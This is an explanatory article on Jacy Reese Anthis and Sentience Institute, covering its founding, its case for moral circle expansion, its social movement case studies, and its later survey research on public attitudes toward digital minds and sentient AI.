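# Jacy Reese Anthis and the research priorities of Sentience Institute

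## How the institute was founded and why it started with farmed animals

Sentience Institute is a small American research nonprofit that studies how people come to care about more kinds of beings. Jacy Reese Anthis and Kelly Anthis (then Kelly Witwicki) founded it in June 2017. Its first subjects were farmed animals and the history of social movements. Today it works mainly on digital minds, meaning digital systems that have, or appear to have, mental faculties such as reasoning, emotion and agency, whether or not they feel anything. Anthis, who published as Jacy Reese until about 2020, is a computational social scientist. Stanford University lists him as a visiting scholar there and a PhD candidate at the University of Chicago.

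Most of the institute's work starts from the idea of a moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account for their own sake. A farmer who keeps hens healthy only because sick hens lay fewer eggs has not included them in the moral circle. The historian William Lecky wrote of such a circle in 1869, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image in 1981. Moral circle expansion is an increase over time in the number and kinds of beings that receive moral consideration.

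In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) gave the phrase a stricter meaning. Under their definition, a community's circle has expanded since an earlier time if it now gives more consideration to beings to whom it previously gave less than full consideration. The change need not be good, so someone can think an expansion was a mistake and still agree that it happened. The definition also counts gains in consideration without subtracting losses. It doesn't specify what to measure, and people's circles look different depending on whether one asks them who matters or observes what they do.

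The institute uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for positive and negative experiences. *The Question of Animal Sentience and Consciousness*, an early essay by Reese, explains that "consciousness" usually covers any experience, such as seeing a colour, but most people who have thought hard about the matter believe happiness and suffering are what count morally. Artificial sentience is the same capacity in an artificial entity such as an AI system.

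The founders came from the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Its members compare causes, usually by asking how large a problem is, how many people already work on it and how much difference extra effort would make. Many also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority.

### The split from Sentience Politics

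Anthis came to this work through charity evaluation. In *Thinking Through "Digital Minds" w/ Jacy Reese-Anthis*, a 10 March 2026 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, he recalled volunteering from about 2013 for Animal Charity Evaluators, which compares animal charities by how much good they do with their money. He sat on its board before he finished a neuroscience degree, then joined as a full-time researcher. He said the organisation had by then done its foundational work, as others had for malaria nets and deworming pills in global health, and he wanted to start something new. He was also talking to literary agents about a book.

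He then worked briefly for Sentience Politics, an animal project that the Effective Altruism Foundation, a group based in Germany and Switzerland, had run since 2014. Kelly Anthis was its director of communications. In 2017 the foundation reviewed its strategy and divided the project into three. According to the foundation's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*, the political campaigning kept the old name and would focus on Switzerland and a national initiative to ban factory farming. Research on animal advocacy went to the new Sentience Institute, and research on the suffering of wild animals stayed with the foundation.

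Anthis remembers that the foundation approached the two of them about spinning off Sentience Politics, and that they offered to take the research side. This account leaves out that both had already been on the project's staff, as they wrote in Sentience Institute's launch post.

The foundation gave the institute $60,000, which had to cover start-up costs and all expenses through December. The founders said they would begin interviewing for a third team member once they had raised another $23,000, and they expected polls and surveys to cost $1,000 to $5,000 each. The Animal Welfare Fund, a donor pool within effective altruism, made an early grant to the institute that November, according to the EA Forum's *Sentience Institute* page.

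Kelly Anthis was the organisation's executive director for its first three years. According to Sentience Institute, she raised its funding, built and managed the website, edited the staff's research and did some research herself. She also hired and managed staff with Jacy Anthis, who was research director. On the podcast, he credited her with setting the institute's direction as well as its branding. Anthis and Paez also thank her for contributing to the initial concept of moral circle expansion, the idea on which the whole research programme depends.

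### Farmed animals first

The founders' mission in 2017 already covered much more than animals. They wanted a society that fully considers the interests of all sentient beings regardless of "sex, race, species, substrate, location, or any other characteristic". Substrate is the material in which a mind runs, such as neurons or silicon chips, so the mission would include a sentient computer program.

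They nonetheless began with farmed animals, and gave practical reasons at launch. The full mission was too large to tackle at once. Farmed animal advocacy was changing fast, as companies gave up caged eggs and products such as the Impossible Burger arrived. There were also groups that could use the institute's research. Animal Charity Evaluators was growing, the Open Philanthropy Project (a large grantmaker) had put tens of millions of dollars into the field, and leading groups such as Mercy For Animals already tried to work from evidence. The institute's first completed project summarised the evidence on disputed questions of strategy, such as whether to persuade individuals or pursue institutional change (in laws, companies and social norms).

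Anthis later gave another reason that is not in the launch post. He said that he and Kelly Anthis had considered founding the institute with a focus on digital sentience, but decided against it largely because a new nonprofit on that subject would have struggled to gain traction or funding.

Public opinion also made farmed animals a good starting point for an institute that wanted to know how concern turns into changed practice. In the institute's first survey on Animals, Food, and Technology (the AFT survey), in 2017, 87% of US adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Alongside that figure, Anthis and Paez noted that about 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms and that the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed around 5 or 6% since 1999. Most people thus already accepted that animals suffer, but very few acted on it.

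### Promises made at launch

The founders said they would judge their own work and change direction, or even disband, if they could do more good elsewhere. If the research produced no new insights that made a significant difference to advocates' decisions, they would shift towards outreach and movement-building. If it did produce such insights but advocates ignored them, the institute would consider carrying out the neglected strategies itself.

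They also promised to publish financial records, internal policies and a page of mistakes, to register the plans of their randomised trials in advance, and to seek outside review of all their research. When a reader asked how they would track progress, they said they planned to make predictions about the movement, such as the rate of corporate welfare reforms, and about themselves, such as how many influential advocates would change their minds because of the research. If they consistently fell below a set minimum, they would record it on the mistakes page and rethink their approach. They cautioned that many specific plans were "still up in the air" and that fundraising and the research itself might have to come before tracking progress. The commitments were unusually concrete for a two-person organisation, but at launch they had no thresholds or dates.

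### The argument from the far future

Besides its practical reasons, the institute had an argument about the far future. Michael Aird, an outside researcher, listed the premises of the institute's reasoning. The first was that most suffering and wellbeing may occur more than a hundred years from now, in beings that humans would by default care little about. Anthis made the argument most fully in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, published on 20 February 2018. It compared moral circle expansion with AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI behave as its designers intend, which was then the default choice for effective altruists who wanted to improve the far future.

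The argument starts from the claim that future minds could vastly outnumber present ones if humanity spreads through space. Anthis and Paez give 10^38 as a possible human population for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. They add that simpler minds would need less energy, so the same resources could support many more of them. Anthis told Into AI Safety that he expects most minds in the far future to be digital.

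How those minds are treated depends on whether the powerful consider their interests. A program that mines asteroids might be able to suffer, but it has no face to arouse sympathy. In 2018 Anthis guessed that there was around a 5 to 30% chance that the moral circle would never include all sentient beings, though he said he was not prepared to justify that figure. He also thought that powerful beings would use weaker ones for labour, experiments and recreation, and as hostages in threats against rivals, and that in some of these uses the suffering itself would serve a purpose. Writers on the subject call the worst such outcomes s-risks, meaning risks of astronomical suffering.

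All this led Anthis to conclude that the expected moral value of the far future is close to zero, and much of the comparison depends on that conclusion. Raising the odds of human survival by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of the value of the future in which humans survive. If that value is roughly zero, so is the gain, but changing how the survivors treat weaker minds could still matter enormously. The same calculation gives a different answer for someone who expects a very good future. Anthis acknowledged this and wrote that his disagreements with optimists had mostly come down to intuition.

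The last step in the argument is that moral circle expansion is neglected. Anthis knew of only one organisation in effective altruism explicitly committed to it, his own, compared with half a dozen or more working on alignment. But he also gave a broader count that includes the charities Animal Charity Evaluators recommended most highly, which had combined budgets of about $7.5 million in 2016. The estimate he cited for all alignment work that year was $6.6 million. On those figures, moral circle expansion had no less funding than alignment, so the argument has to rest on how few people were pursuing moral change *for the sake of* the far future.

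Anthis and Paez later restated the core ethical argument in a way that relies on fewer forecasts. They argue that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent, and that humans currently consider the interests of only some of them. One can accept both claims without being a utilitarian or believing that all sentient beings matter equally. Anthis and Paez also suggest that concern for farmed animals may be a "gateway" to concern for future beings very unlike humans, an uncertain claim on which the entire 2017 decision to start with farmed animals depends.

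### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Gregory Lewis, who had donated $1,000 to the institute on condition that Anthis publish the 2018 post. Lewis doubted that a wide moral circle among AI designers was either necessary or sufficient for a good outcome. Designers with narrow sympathies might still build a system that learns better values than theirs, and designers with wide sympathies could fail through selfishness, an arms race or a technical error. He also thought farmed animal campaigns were an odd way to influence the people who build AI, and said that a petting zoo at DeepMind, the AI company, seemed better targeted.

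Anthis said the considerations made sense and that on the general point he had little to add to his post, but he defended the choice of farmed animals. He argued that they resemble the victims in the futures he feared, vast numbers of sentient beings whom most of society ignores, far more closely than pets or the global poor do. He thought direct outreach to AI researchers would look aggressive and provoke a backlash, and that it would be hard to move such a small group far from the views of everyone around them. This answers the petting zoo objection, but it is a weaker reply to Lewis's first point because it does not show that the designers' sympathies would decide the outcome.

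Anthis made some concessions on whether the work is better than alignment research in practice. He said the most compelling argument against his position was that technical research is more tractable. He guessed that alignment was "a little more tractable" and agreed that it had a better track record, which he attributed largely to its greater resources.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had argued in 2013 against making moral advocacy a priority, partly because people's values change when they think them over. Several commenters on the 2018 post similarly argued that a well-designed AI would act on what people would want after long reflection, and that this reflection should widen the moral circle without advocacy. Anthis replied that the result of reflection can depend heavily on the values people start with. His essay on consciousness gives a deeper reason. He holds that the question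 "is this insect conscious?" has no answer for science to discover because the word "conscious" is too vague, much as no survey could settle whether a 282-metre hill is a mountain until someone picks a cutoff. If so, science cannot bring everyone to agree on which beings count. This argument will persuade only people who share his view of the mind, which is contested.

Christiano had also worried that campaigns for competing values cancel each other out. One commenter imagined Christians, libertarians and nationalists all reasoning as Anthis did, and everyone spending their money on propaganda. Anthis conceded that his cause competes with other people's values more than preventing extinction does. But he argued that few people are deeply committed to a small moral circle, and said he had never heard anyone say they liked to keep theirs small. He acknowledged that this becomes less true as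 the proposed circle expands to include insects and simple programs.

The moral circle could also expand too far. A community that shares limited resources with beings that do not matter morally wrongs those that do. Anthis and Paez answer that, under moral uncertainty, we should weigh each option by our credence in the theories that favour it, and that including all sentient beings does well by this standard. They add that history contains many more wrongful exclusions than wrongful inclusions. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises the separate concern that efforts to include a neglected group can backfire. Anthis had acknowledged this risk in 2018, giving the example of a confrontational protest that puts people off animal rights.

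Another objection is that moral change may not last, since public sympathy can fade, whereas an AI that stays aligned needs no further effort. Anthis thought there was a significant chance that advanced AI would lock in humanity's values, preserving any progress made beforehand. He also saw no natural level to which concern for others tends to return. Anthis and Paez likewise think groups such as women or children are unlikely to lose the moral consideration they have won, and worry more that it will stop expanding before it reaches everyone.

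Anthis and Paez's evidence is mixed. Some societies now give less weight to dead ancestors than they once did, and the rise of factory farming has narrowed the moral circle if it is judged by people's conduct, even as their stated concern for animals has grown. Effective Thesis, which suggests research topics to students, still lists the persistence of such changes as a research question. Anthis and Paez looked for historical signs that one expansion leads to another and cited William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade and helped found Britain's main animal protection society. They acknowledged that rising wealth might explain both kinds of progress.

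## What the institute drew from the history of social movements

Sentience Institute's researchers studied past movements and technologies, reconstructing what advocates did and what followed, to draw lessons for people who run campaigns today. Farmed animal groups have to decide, for instance, whether to spend money persuading shoppers to give up meat or lobbying for a law. Nobody can run an experiment to find out which would end animal farming, but researchers can study a few cruel industries that did end.

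### How the case studies work

Jamie Harris, a researcher at the institute, wrote most of its studies of social movements. In *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, Harris (2021) explained that the institute looked for movements resembling the ones it wanted to advise. It considered whether a movement had clear beneficiaries, whether they or their allies led it, how recent it was, and how far the harmful practice was part of daily life. The institute gave low priority to US civil rights, gay rights and Indian independence, which other advocates often cite, largely because they were a poor match on these features. Harris suggested that the climate group Extinction Rebellion may have made a mistake by taking suffragettes and civil rights protesters as its models, because they were fighting for their own rights, while environmentalists mostly act for others.

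The choice still depended on what Harris called a subjective weighting of many factors, including how much evidence was available. He gives British antislavery, the first movement the institute studied, as an example of a case that compares poorly because it happened so long ago.

The reports rely mostly on existing work by historians and social scientists, since that is much quicker than archival research. Kelly Anthis also read parliamentary records for the antislavery study, because she had questions about tactics that may not have interested historians. Each report separates its chronology from its strategic lessons so that readers can check one against the other. The researchers tried to establish that a factor probably contributed to an outcome, but not how much. This limits the reports' usefulness to an advocate with one budget, who needs to know which of two tactics mattered more.

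In *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?*, Harris (2019) considered how much we can learn from a single case. A lesson from history is only as good as the causal claim behind it. If the 1963 March on Washington caused the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, that suggests peaceful mass demonstrations are a good way to win laws. But other protests, violent resistance or the wider political situation might have mattered more. Historians have argued about the causes of the First World War for a century without settling how important each one was.

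Harris ended up giving significantly less weight to most individual cases and more to patterns that recur across movements or countries. Anthis, who edited the post, said his view of how much history can teach advocates had not discernibly changed. Several staff members also suspected that academic historians disagree partly because journals and universities reward them for challenging accepted interpretations. They may be right, but the institute depends on historical evidence, which gives its staff a reason to favor this explanation.

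### The British antislavery movement

*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis 2017) examines why Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. The institute's two founders, Kelly Anthis (the first author) and Jacy Reese Anthis, based their account mainly on *Bury the Chains*, a popular history by Adam Hochschild, and added other histories and parliamentary records.

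The campaigners who formed a committee in 1787 targeted the slave trade because a ban on slavery would have conflicted with property law and colonial autonomy. They expected slavery to die out once ships stopped bringing new captives, since deaths outnumbered births in the West Indies, but it survived. In 1823 a new society began campaigning for gradual emancipation. Parliament agreed to milder reforms, such as restrictions on whipping, but left enforcement to the colonial legislatures, which did almost nothing. Moderate politicians lost patience, and women's antislavery societies demanded immediate emancipation. About one adult in seven signed a petition, and in 1833 the House of Commons voted for abolition by 206 to 89.

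Anthis and Anthis drew their main lesson from comparing Britain's political campaign against slavery with attempts to change what people bought. They considered the comparison relatively strong evidence against making consumer change the priority. A boycott of West Indian sugar peaked in 1792, when 4 to 6% of the population took part and sugar sales fell by a third to a half, but the economic damage didn't last. Many of the boycotters were women, who could not vote, so the boycott probably took little effort away from politics. In the United States, the "free produce" movement asked people to avoid everything made by enslaved workers. It never caught on, and within two decades leaders such as William Lloyd Garrison had abandoned it for political work. Anthis and Anthis suggested that advocates who do ask people to change what they buy should pick one symbol of the problem, as sugar was, and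 present the request as support for a political campaign.

They also recommended a large reform that the public can accept and that removes a whole part of the industry, as the ban on the slave trade did. Their candidates included bans on cages and even on slaughterhouses. Nearly half of US adults supported a slaughterhouse ban in the institute's own 2017 poll. Advocates do not need to convert most people to vegetarianism first. Around two-fifths of Manchester's adults probably signed a petition against the slave trade, although the town's economy depended on cotton that enslaved people had picked.

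Another lesson concerns whether small welfare reforms build momentum or make the public complacent, which animal advocates have long disputed. Anthis and Anthis thought momentum the more likely result, provided that advocates present each reform as a step towards ending the institution and don't exaggerate how much it helps the victims. It also helps if the industry fails to comply, as the planters did. But by the 1820s the British public knew that the campaigners wanted to end slavery, whereas few people today see the end of animal farming as a real possibility, so they could easily think a cage-free egg law settles the issue.

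### Where the analogy weakens

Anthis and Anthis warned that crude comparisons between slavery and animal farming can demean Black people and reinforce racism. They based their own comparison on the claim that both institutions treated sentient individuals as property.

They also listed many differences. Abolition did not take sugar away from anyone, because sugar tastes the same whoever grows it, but a ban on animal farming today would deprive people of meat, eggs and milk. For this reason they suggested developing plant-based and cultured substitutes before pushing for a major political goal. Most Britons never saw a plantation, while most people in Western countries eat animals several times a day. The economic comparison favors animal advocates, since slavery may have supplied about 5% of British national income, while all of US agriculture, crops included, accounts for about 0.7% of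 the country's GDP.

The most troubling difference is that enslaved people could revolt. In the Jamaican rising that began in late 1831, they burned more than 200 plantations, and officials warned that Britain might lose its colonies as France had lost Haiti. Anthis and Anthis are inconsistent about how much this mattered. They write that failed rebellions seem to have had little if any positive effect on abolition as a political act, but also that resistance and grassroots activism mattered more than people used to think, and that revolts made slavery costly and dangerous to maintain. In a separate antislavery study, Animal Charity Evaluators also credits a failed rising in Demerara with eventually making the British more favourable to emancipation. If fear of further revolts moved Parliament, then petitions deserve less of the credit, and farmed animals have no comparable way to apply pressure.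 Anthis and Anthis suggested that small reforms that raise farmers' costs might be the nearest substitute.

Abolition may have had other causes besides the movement's advocacy. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the electorate and was set to halve the number of MPs with West Indian interests, though the historian Robert Fogel thought the 1833 abolition bill would have passed without electoral reform because aristocrats wanted to placate the public. Slavery had also become less profitable, and the government bought off the owners with compensation worth roughly 40% of the national budget. The historian Christopher Brown argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the only lasting antislavery movement grew out of an unusual set of political, social and religious circumstances. If Brown is right, the tactics that advocates copy from the movement may have contributed least to its success.

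### Technologies, prisons and Fair Trade

J. Mohorčich, a research fellow at the institute, studied how new technologies spread. One study examined French nuclear power for lessons about how institutions might adopt meat grown from cells. Another compared how genetically modified food fared in the United States and Europe. According to Harris (2019), in *How is SI Research Different from Existing Social Movement Literature*, the second study was meant to help people promoting new and potentially controversial foods, not to reach firm conclusions about which causes mattered most. Unlike a history of a single country, a comparison of regions lets a researcher look at what differed between the places where a technology succeeded and those where it met resistance.

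In 2020 Harris published studies of the US anti-death-penalty and prisoners' rights movements. He concluded that both movements were fragile because they relied heavily on the courts at times. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, but the ruling provoked a backlash and the victory was temporary. Prisoners' lawsuits improved conditions but may also have encouraged the construction of more prisons, and the movement did little to stop the prison population from growing.

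One reason Anthis (2020) gave for studying prisoners' rights, in *2020 End of Year Summary*, was that prisoners' circumstances require the movement to be "primarily ally-based", and so more like animal advocacy than most movements, which victims lead. Like animals, prisoners cannot vote in most states or march outside a legislature. But prisoners did much of the work themselves, which makes their movement a weaker match for animal advocacy than Anthis's description implies. Cooper v. Pate, the 1964 Supreme Court case that opened federal courts to complaints about prison conditions, began with a suit that an inmate filed without a lawyer, and there were more than 200 prison uprisings between 1968 and 1975.

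The international Fair Trade movement, the subject of Harris's 2021 study, is closer in this respect because shoppers and charities in rich countries campaign for producers elsewhere. Harris found that marketing had made many more people aware of Fair Trade but had not widely changed what they bought. Working with mainstream companies also seems to have lowered certification standards. In its summary of the study, Sentience Institute advised advocates to transform existing supply chains instead of building new ones and to defend their labels against dilution.

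### From history to advice

The institute used the case studies in its first project, the *Summary of Evidence for Foundational Questions in Effective Animal Advocacy*. It covers whether to focus on individuals or institutions, and whether to argue from animal protection, the environment or human health. Its evidence includes historical cases, randomised trials and intuition. Researchers in the field whom the institute surveyed in 2017 differed widely on how much weight history deserved.

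Anthis took the argument to general readers in his 2018 book *The End of Animal Farming*, which urged advocates to work more on changing institutions and less on converting individuals. His 2020 academic paper, *Institutional Change and the Limitations of Consumer Activism*, argues that institutional change is usually more effective than the movement's traditional focus on personal diets. According to Sentience Institute's *2019 End of Year Summary*, the institute also advised four new nonprofits and a cultivated meat startup that year, and continued to advise several major nonprofits.

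Harris (2021), in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, then looked for patterns across the institute's five movement studies, which by then included one on the US anti-abortion movement. He added work by outside researchers on children's rights, environmentalism, climate change and antislavery. The institute's annual summary picked out four lessons:

- **Put institutions before individuals.** In 2016 the largest US farmed animal groups spent 46% of their resources on public opinion and personal diets, and only 7% on policy and law. Harris recommended moving some of that money towards legislation, which can change people's behaviour and opinions as well as the rules.
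- **Use more kinds of institutional tactics.** Animal groups concentrated on pressuring companies. Harris thought small investments in lobbying, litigation and other methods might produce surprisingly large gains, because each probably has some easy victories left.
- **Look for ways around public opinion.** Legislators sometimes act without public support, so advocates can approach them directly. This is more promising for technical rules such as food labelling than for an openly moral question, and in places where opponents can't easily force a referendum.
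- **Worry less about publicity.** Harris found weak evidence that a high public profile can make laws harder to pass, perhaps especially unpopular ones.

He also warned about the side effects of small reforms and advised campaigners not to present an improved cage or barn as the end of cruelty.

For artificial sentience, Harris recommended building a credible, professional movement before trying to mobilise the public. He expected many of the issues to be technical, so officials might pay little attention to public opinion. As part of his evidence, he contrasted Britain's Abolition Committee, whose leaders included members of Parliament, with the American Anti-Slavery Society, which grew rapidly through mass campaigning but won little for enslaved people until it changed its approach. But in the institute's own antislavery study, Anthis and Anthis found that Quakers had carefully lobbied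 MPs and judges before 1787 and seem to have failed, though they may have helped later efforts succeed.

### How much the evidence can support

Harris scored each movement on its success and on the share of resources it devoted to different tactics, then calculated which scores were correlated. The numbers are less precise than they look, because he assigned the scores himself and the shares of resources were his "rough impression". The material covered only about eight movements, although he scored the American and European branches of two of them separately. These cases are also not independent, because antislavery appears in three of the underlying sets of case studies and activists in different countries learned from one another.

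The analysis also has a multiple comparisons problem. Harris created 43 measures, which can be paired in 903 ways. If none of them were related and he had tested every pair, about 45 would still have passed his threshold for significance by chance. He did not test them all, and he left out some significant results that he thought especially misleading. That may have been sensible, but it gave his judgement a large role in determining which patterns he reported. He acknowledged the limits of statistics on such small samples and called the exercise only one input to his thinking.

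Some of the results don't fit the institute's advice well. Movements that relied more on corporate campaigns tended to be less successful, which Harris admitted was weak evidence against the institute's preference for institutional change, since pressuring companies is one of the most common institutional tactics. Movements that spent more on education and changing attitudes tended to do better. That seems to count against bypassing public opinion, though Harris suggested that such work might help mainly by mobilising supporters. Institutional and individual change also tended to occur together, so the history supports combining them more than choosing one over the other.

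Anthis and Anthis had drawn almost the opposite lesson from the antislavery record to that of *Abolition Then and Now*, an academic article comparing the two movements. The article treats legislative activism as a potentially problematic route to ending the exploitation of animals and discusses consumer resistance as an alternative.

A member of the protest group Animal Rebellion, commenting on the 2021 synthesis, worried that avoiding public opinion would win early technical fights but leave the movement without the public support it needed when it tried to ban factory farming. He added that Extinction Rebellion seemed to have shifted British opinion for about £500,000. Harris replied that opinion often follows policy, so early laws could build support for later ones. But he conceded that a law can provoke a backlash if the movement is not ready to defend it, and he could see a case for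 starting with lower-stakes issues.

Independent assessment of the case studies is scarce. Faunalytics' *What Can British Anti-Slavery Teach Us About Animal Advocacy?* called the 2017 study "thorough and careful", but its reviewer, Harris (2018), had given the founders feedback on the study and later worked for them. Animal Charity Evaluators welcomed the antislavery study after closing its own programme of social movement research. It regretted that, in its eagerness to learn from other movements through that programme, it had neglected to consider how to build coalitions with them.

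## How and why the focus moved to artificial sentience and digital minds

Sentience Institute added artificial sentience as a second subject in late 2020 while continuing its work on farmed animals, according to its summary of 2021. Its 2020 publications contain few signs of the change. In his summary dated 27 November 2020, Anthis still presented artificial beings as a group to reach after factory farming had ended. A review of the literature on artificial entities was in draft, but nearly all the research finished that year concerned animals or social movements.

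By the end of 2022, digital minds had replaced factory farming as Sentience Institute's main research focus, though some work on factory farming would continue thanks to donors who cared most about it (Sentience Institute, 2022). A year later, the institute was using earmarked donations to pay for its remaining factory farming projects, including the AFT survey, and called factory farming "our focus before 2021" (Sentience Institute, 2023). The change was more gradual than that phrase suggests, since the institute worked on both subjects in 2021.

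Anthis remembers turning to AI earlier. On the Into AI Safety podcast he said that *The End of Animal Farming* felt like a good culmination of his work for farmed animals, and that when it came out in 2018 he meant to move the explicit focus of his work to AI. His interest does go back that far, as his February 2018 essay was largely about digital minds. But he also said he had been focused on them since then, which fits less well with what the institute was publishing. In 2020 its output still included work on consumer activism, meat substitutes and ways to get people to eat fewer animal products. Anthis probably decided to change focus around 2018, and the institute followed two years later.

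### Two accounts of the reasons

When a reader asked in 2021 why the institute was paying more attention to artificial sentience, Ali Ladak, one of its researchers, gave practical reasons. Besides the founders' early doubts about funding, Ladak pointed out that in 2017 nobody was doing several obvious farmed animal projects, such as the movement case studies and a national survey. By 2021 other groups were doing much more farmed animal research, and new ones had taken up the welfare of wild animals, but no organisation was building a field around artificial sentience.

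Anthis describes the move as a natural continuation of his argument from numbers, which leads from farmed animals to wild animals and then to digital minds. This explains why AI was always on the list of priorities, but not why the focus moved when it did, because the argument was as good in 2017 as in 2020.

Ladak's account explains the timing better, though its argument about funding is weak. If lack of money kept the founders away from the subject in 2017, funding should have improved by 2020, and it is not clear that it had. In the same 2021 summary, the institute complained that its work fell outside the scope of many funders because it spanned animals, AI, social change and longtermism. Ladak's argument that the institute was no longer needed as much in farmed animal research is more convincing.

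The institute later gave other reasons for the shift. In 2021 it cited rapid growth in the academic literature, which it hoped to influence early. In 2022 it cited progress in AI and the case of Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google fired after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. ChatGPT appeared five days after the institute published that year's summary. These events could not have prompted the decision, which the institute made in 2020, but they made it look well timed.

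The claim that nobody was building the field is now out of date. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of that year's developments, the Digital Sentience Consortium issued the first large-scale funding call for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, coordinated it.

The institute presented the change as a collective decision and did not say who made it. Anthis made the early case for it and later wrote the research agenda, but colleagues led much of the research. Harris was first author of the literature review, Ladak of the main experiment testing which AIs people care about, and Aikaterina Manoli of a study of chatbot companions. The institute credits research fellow Janet Pauketat with leading its survey on AI.

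### From "artificial sentience" to "digital minds"

In their 2021 literature review, Harris and Anthis identified 294 relevant items. They found broad agreement that artificial entities could warrant moral consideration, though writers reached that view for very different reasons. They also found little empirical social science, a gap the institute planned to help fill. A history of AI rights research followed in 2022, tracing several streams of academic thought whose authors had rarely cited one another until the 2010s.

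Some early results were discouraging for anyone hoping to widen the moral circle quickly. In a 2021 experiment, researchers encouraged people to take the perspective of a farmed pig or an artificial entity and found no overall effect on their moral attitudes.

The vocabulary changed next. *Key Questions for Digital Minds* (Anthis, 2023) defined a digital mind as "an artificial entity with mental faculties", such as emotion, autonomy and self-awareness. Anthis traced the term to a 1999 book by Bart Kosko, who used it for a human brain whose neurons are gradually replaced by chips, but believed he was the first to define it explicitly. Later in 2023, the institute wrote of AIs that "have or are perceived as having" such faculties. By December 2024, Anthis had settled on systems that "appear to have" them, the wording used in *2024 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2024). Within two years, the definition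 had moved from the faculties a system has to those it appears to have, which suits an organisation that mostly studies people's reactions.

Anthis has given two reasons for preferring the term "digital minds". He thinks "artificial" suggests something fake and leads people to underestimate what the systems can do. He also thinks "mind" lets people ask separately whether a system reasons, has emotions or has agency. But he told Into AI Safety that he was not sure he would want everyone to start calling all current AI systems digital minds.

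The new term also changed the institute's relation to AI safety. In 2018 Anthis had treated moral circle expansion and AI alignment as competing uses of money and effort. In the 2023 agenda he presented digital minds research as a way for social scientists to contribute to AI safety. He suggested that including AIs in the moral circle could reduce conflict with humans and the risk of extinction. He also suggested that it might be necessary for alignment, since it is hard to align the goals of two groups when one oppresses the other. He supported these suggestions only with general reasoning.

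The agenda has five questions:

- What digital minds will exist, soon and in the long run?
- How will humans react to them?
- What is their philosophical nature?
- How will they interact, and what society will result?
- Which strategies would most improve futures that contain them?

Anthis acknowledged that most of the institute's work has been on the second. He also proposed putting research before public policy or outreach, because first impressions can stick, as he thought they had with genetically modified food and nuclear energy. A few studies might easily change which message looked best. But he warned against waiting too long, in case worse ideas took hold.

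### The AIMS survey

The largest part of this research is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which began in 2021. The institute registers its plans in advance and recruits US adults through commercial panels such as Ipsos. It matches the sample to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, then weights the answers to correct any remaining mismatch. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reported the first results, combining 3,500 responses from the 2021 survey and two 2023 surveys (a repeat of the main questions and a one-off supplement on AI safety).

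Respondents read definitions of the key terms, then say how much they agree with statements such as "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". The published percentages count everyone who agrees at least somewhat and exclude those with no opinion, so they are higher than the share of all adults who agree. Most of the moral statements in the main survey concern *sentient* AIs, so someone who thinks no machine will ever feel anything can still agree that a sentient one would deserve respect.

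In 2021, 75% of survey respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, and 48% agreed that they deserve a place in the moral circle. The institute's staff and users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, had tried to predict the results. They underestimated moral concern on 18 questions and overestimated it on six. People who cared more about animals and the environment also tended to care more about sentient AIs. This fits the institute's old hope that concern for animals could lead to concern for machines, but a correlation doesn't prove that one leads to the other.

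By 2023, after ChatGPT's release, an index of moral concern for particular kinds of AI had risen significantly, as had the tendency to see minds in AI, the sense of threat, and support for bans. The share of respondents who thought that some AIs were already sentient did not change significantly. In 2023, 20% thought so and 37% were unsure, while 10% said that ChatGPT was sentient. 39% supported a "bill of rights" to protect the wellbeing of sentient AIs, and 68% agreed that people must not cause large language models unnecessary suffering if the models develop the capacity to suffer.

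Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) found in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* that people who saw AI as dangerous tended to show less concern for how AIs are treated. Their measure of caution included support for a ban on sentient AI, so such support probably reflects fear of AI more than worry about its suffering. They raised the possibility that warnings about AI risk could reduce moral consideration for AIs, and called for experiments to test it. The pattern holds between individuals at one time, but across the public as a whole, fear and moral concern both rose from 2021 to 2023.

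The third main wave, in November and December 2024, was used to test the survey method as well as to measure public opinion. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to 1,099 adults from the usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. In the panel sample, 17% believed that sentient AIs exist, compared with 11% on Prolific, where people were also less morally concerned about AI and saw less risk in it. Prolific users were better educated, more liberal and much more likely to have talked to an AI. But the measured demographic differences explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers can't fix such a sample simply by reweighting it. This is a problem for the field and for the institute, which had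 used 300 Prolific users in its 2022 study of which people care about AI.

Measured support for banning sentient AI depends considerably on survey method. Support was 58% in 2021, 62% in the main 2023 survey and 66% in 2024. But it was 69.5% in the 2023 supplement, which asked about risk and safety before moral questions, and 57% in the 2024 Prolific sample. The gap between the two 2023 surveys is about twice the rise from 2021 to the main 2023 survey. Majority support for a ban is fairly certain, but the trend is much less so, and Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about trends from 2021 to 2024.

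Pauketat (2026) reported in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute had run another wave and a supplement in 2025, but gave no results. On the podcast in March 2026, Anthis said his most surprising recent finding was that moral concern for AIs had fallen over the past few years, based on unpublished results about a month old. He didn't know why, but suggested that people may now see AI as a threat to human identity. If the finding holds up, the rise from 2021 to 2023 was not the start of a steady expansion.

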